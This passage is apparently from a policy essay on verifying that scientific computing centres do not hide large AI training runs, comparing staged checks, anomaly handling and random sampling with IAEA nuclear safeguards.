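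Two states could instead allow each other a fixed amount of unexamined computing. To rule out a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, the allowance would have to be below 7 million H100-hours, or about 800 H100s running continuously. But the largest weapons computers have tens of thousands of accelerators, so the laboratories would have to move their weapons work to chips that are bad at AI training, or the states would have to accept an allowance large enough to hide such a run.

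### Checking in stages

A centre can spare most scientists these burdens by checking further only when it has a reason to. Heim and colleagues argue similarly that commercial clouds can keep the burden low by concentrating on the few customers at the frontier of AI.

Nuclear inspection also depends on size. The IAEA measures material in effective kilograms, a unit that takes account of its type and enrichment. A facility with no more than five of them gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger facility with plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is

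$$30\sqrt{L}$$

where L is the number of effective kilograms, although the limit is never below 450 days. Four times as much material therefore at most doubles the limit. A similar limit for computing centres would protect them from a verifier who never stopped asking.

For AI training, the size limit should apply to a project's total over a year, so that nobody can avoid it by splitting up jobs. Seferis and Fist set their threshold for a single job at a hundredth of the legal limit. Under the European limit of 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 H100-hours. Nearly every INCITE project would exceed this threshold, while most users of a university cluster would probably fall below it.

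Nothing changes for users whose jobs fall below the threshold. For example, a doctoral student who simulates a protein on eight H100s for ten days uses 1,920 chip-hours. She submits the job as usual, and the verifier does not contact her.

Above the threshold, the centre keeps records automatically. In the climate team, which has 600,000 chip-hours, a scientist enters the grid, the number of time steps and the expected speed before the run, mostly copying them from the proposal. The centre's software then records the chips, the hours and the program version, and stores telemetry and checkpoint fingerprints. The scientist does nothing more unless the run differs greatly from the forecast.

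When the monitor flags an anomaly, staff ask the user to explain it. Suppose a chemist's electronic-structure job has used 200,000 chip-hours, and the monitor flags its heavy low-precision matrix work. Staff leave the job running while they check. They email the chemist, who explains that the program now emulates 64-bit arithmetic on the low-precision units. She names the software library and runs a ten-minute test in front of them. The test's telemetry matches the job's, so staff save the recording and don't ask about that version of the program again.

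Staff re-run part of a team's work only if the team's answer to their questions is inadequate. For example, an astrophysics team might forecast 700,000 chip-hours and use 1.5 million. The team says its adaptive grid grew, but its log is too incomplete to prove this. Staff pick 29 segments at random and re-run them, timing each one. The team has to supply the saved states and help rebuild the program, which may take several days. If each segment needs 1,000 chip-hours, the re-runs use about 2% of the original computing time, which should come from the centre's own share of the machine. If the results match the originals and the segments take as long as the team claimed, staff close the case.

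With some invented figures, one can follow the 10,000 genuine jobs and 10 hidden runs through these stages. Suppose 300 of the genuine jobs and all of the hidden runs belong to projects above the line, and that nine out of ten honest scientists can answer the question satisfactorily:

| Stage | Genuine jobs | Hidden runs |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10,000 | 10 |
| In projects above the size limit | 300 | 10 |
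| Flagged, at 3.06% and 95% | 9 | 9 or 10 |
| Re-run after a poor answer | 1 | 9 or 10 if no liar is believed, 5 if half are |

The size limit does the most to protect honest users, cutting false alarms from 306 to about nine. Questioning users is the weakest stage for the verifier, because a good liar can get past it, so staff should ask for something they can test, as they did with the chemist, rather than accept a plausible explanation.

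### How nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly

In nuclear safeguards, inspectors normally look for an innocent explanation of a discrepancy before making an accusation. The IAEA glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency in a facility's records, or between those records and a state's reports or the inspectors' observations. If they find no innocent explanation, the agency may determine that declared material is missing.

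An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from a state diverting material or misusing equipment. The term also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion, such as refused access or a question left unresolved after follow-up. Under this approach, being flagged does not mean a scientist has done anything wrong, but refusing to answer creates a new problem.

*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a paper from a US national laboratory, states that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, says in Article 4(d) that the agency "shall provide the State the opportunity to clarify", as quoted by Iran Watch, a website on Iran's weapons programmes. A fact sheet from the US Department of Energy (2021) lists answering requests for clarification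 among the inspected state's duties, and resolving a question or inconsistency among the reasons for inspectors to visit.

Inspectors also need a rule for deciding which differences to ask about. No measurement is exact, so the books of a plant that processes nuclear material rarely balance. The IAEA estimates the standard deviation σ of the imbalance, and typically treats the imbalance as significant if it is more than 2σ or 3σ from zero.

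A verifier could treat chip-hours the same way. Suppose σ is 60,000 chip-hours for the climate run and the errors follow a normal distribution. Among 1,000 honest jobs, a limit of 2σ would flag about 23 for using too many hours, and a limit of 3σ would flag only one or two. But the 2σ limit leaves room for 120,000 unexplained chip-hours, enough for 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training, and the 3σ limit leaves room for 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In the nuclear version of this trick, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the cheat leaves the records unfalsified and hopes that the measurement error is large enough to hide the loss. Better estimates of what a simulation needs would reduce both false alarms and the room to hide training.

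### Should the checks be stricter?

Lighter checks invite abuse when operators can predict which projects will get them. If operators know that small projects escape checking, a dishonest one will declare many small projects. If a centre exempts a program after one good explanation, that program becomes an attractive cover for undeclared training. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several could be combined for one large run.

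An honest centre can reasonably reply that training a 10^25 FLOP model below the threshold would take about 100 projects of nearly 70,000 chip-hours each, with 100 investigators who either join the deception or don't notice it. This argument fails for a dishonest operator, who can invent the investigators.

Random checks are a better answer, and can be done without troubling many people. Suppose the operator hides its 100 false projects among 9,900 genuine ones that average 2,000 chip-hours. The false projects are 1% of the total but use 26% of the chip-hours. If the verifier picks projects in proportion to their chip-hours, ten picks have a 95% chance of including a false one. The doctoral student's chance of being picked is less than one in a thousand. Nuclear inspectors already use this approach, as the IAEA is allowed to make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of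 random sampling. A centre could also limit each exemption to one project and one version of the program, and occasionally repeat the test.

The opposite objection is that checks would burden scientists to guard against a threat nobody has yet seen. The verification proposals describe how an operator might disguise training as a simulation, but they cite no real case. The burden on scientists is certain, and would fall partly on people studying diseases or the climate. A researcher with a two-year contract can't easily spare a month to satisfy an inspector.

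This is a good argument against re-running every simulation or putting all scientific work into confidential computing. It is weaker against automatic records, which make little extra work for scientists and which centres already keep in part. Few centres look for disguised training, so the lack of known cases is also poor evidence that there are none. If centres recorded telemetry and chip-hours now, they could measure how often genuine codes cause false alarms before any rule requires them to question a scientist.
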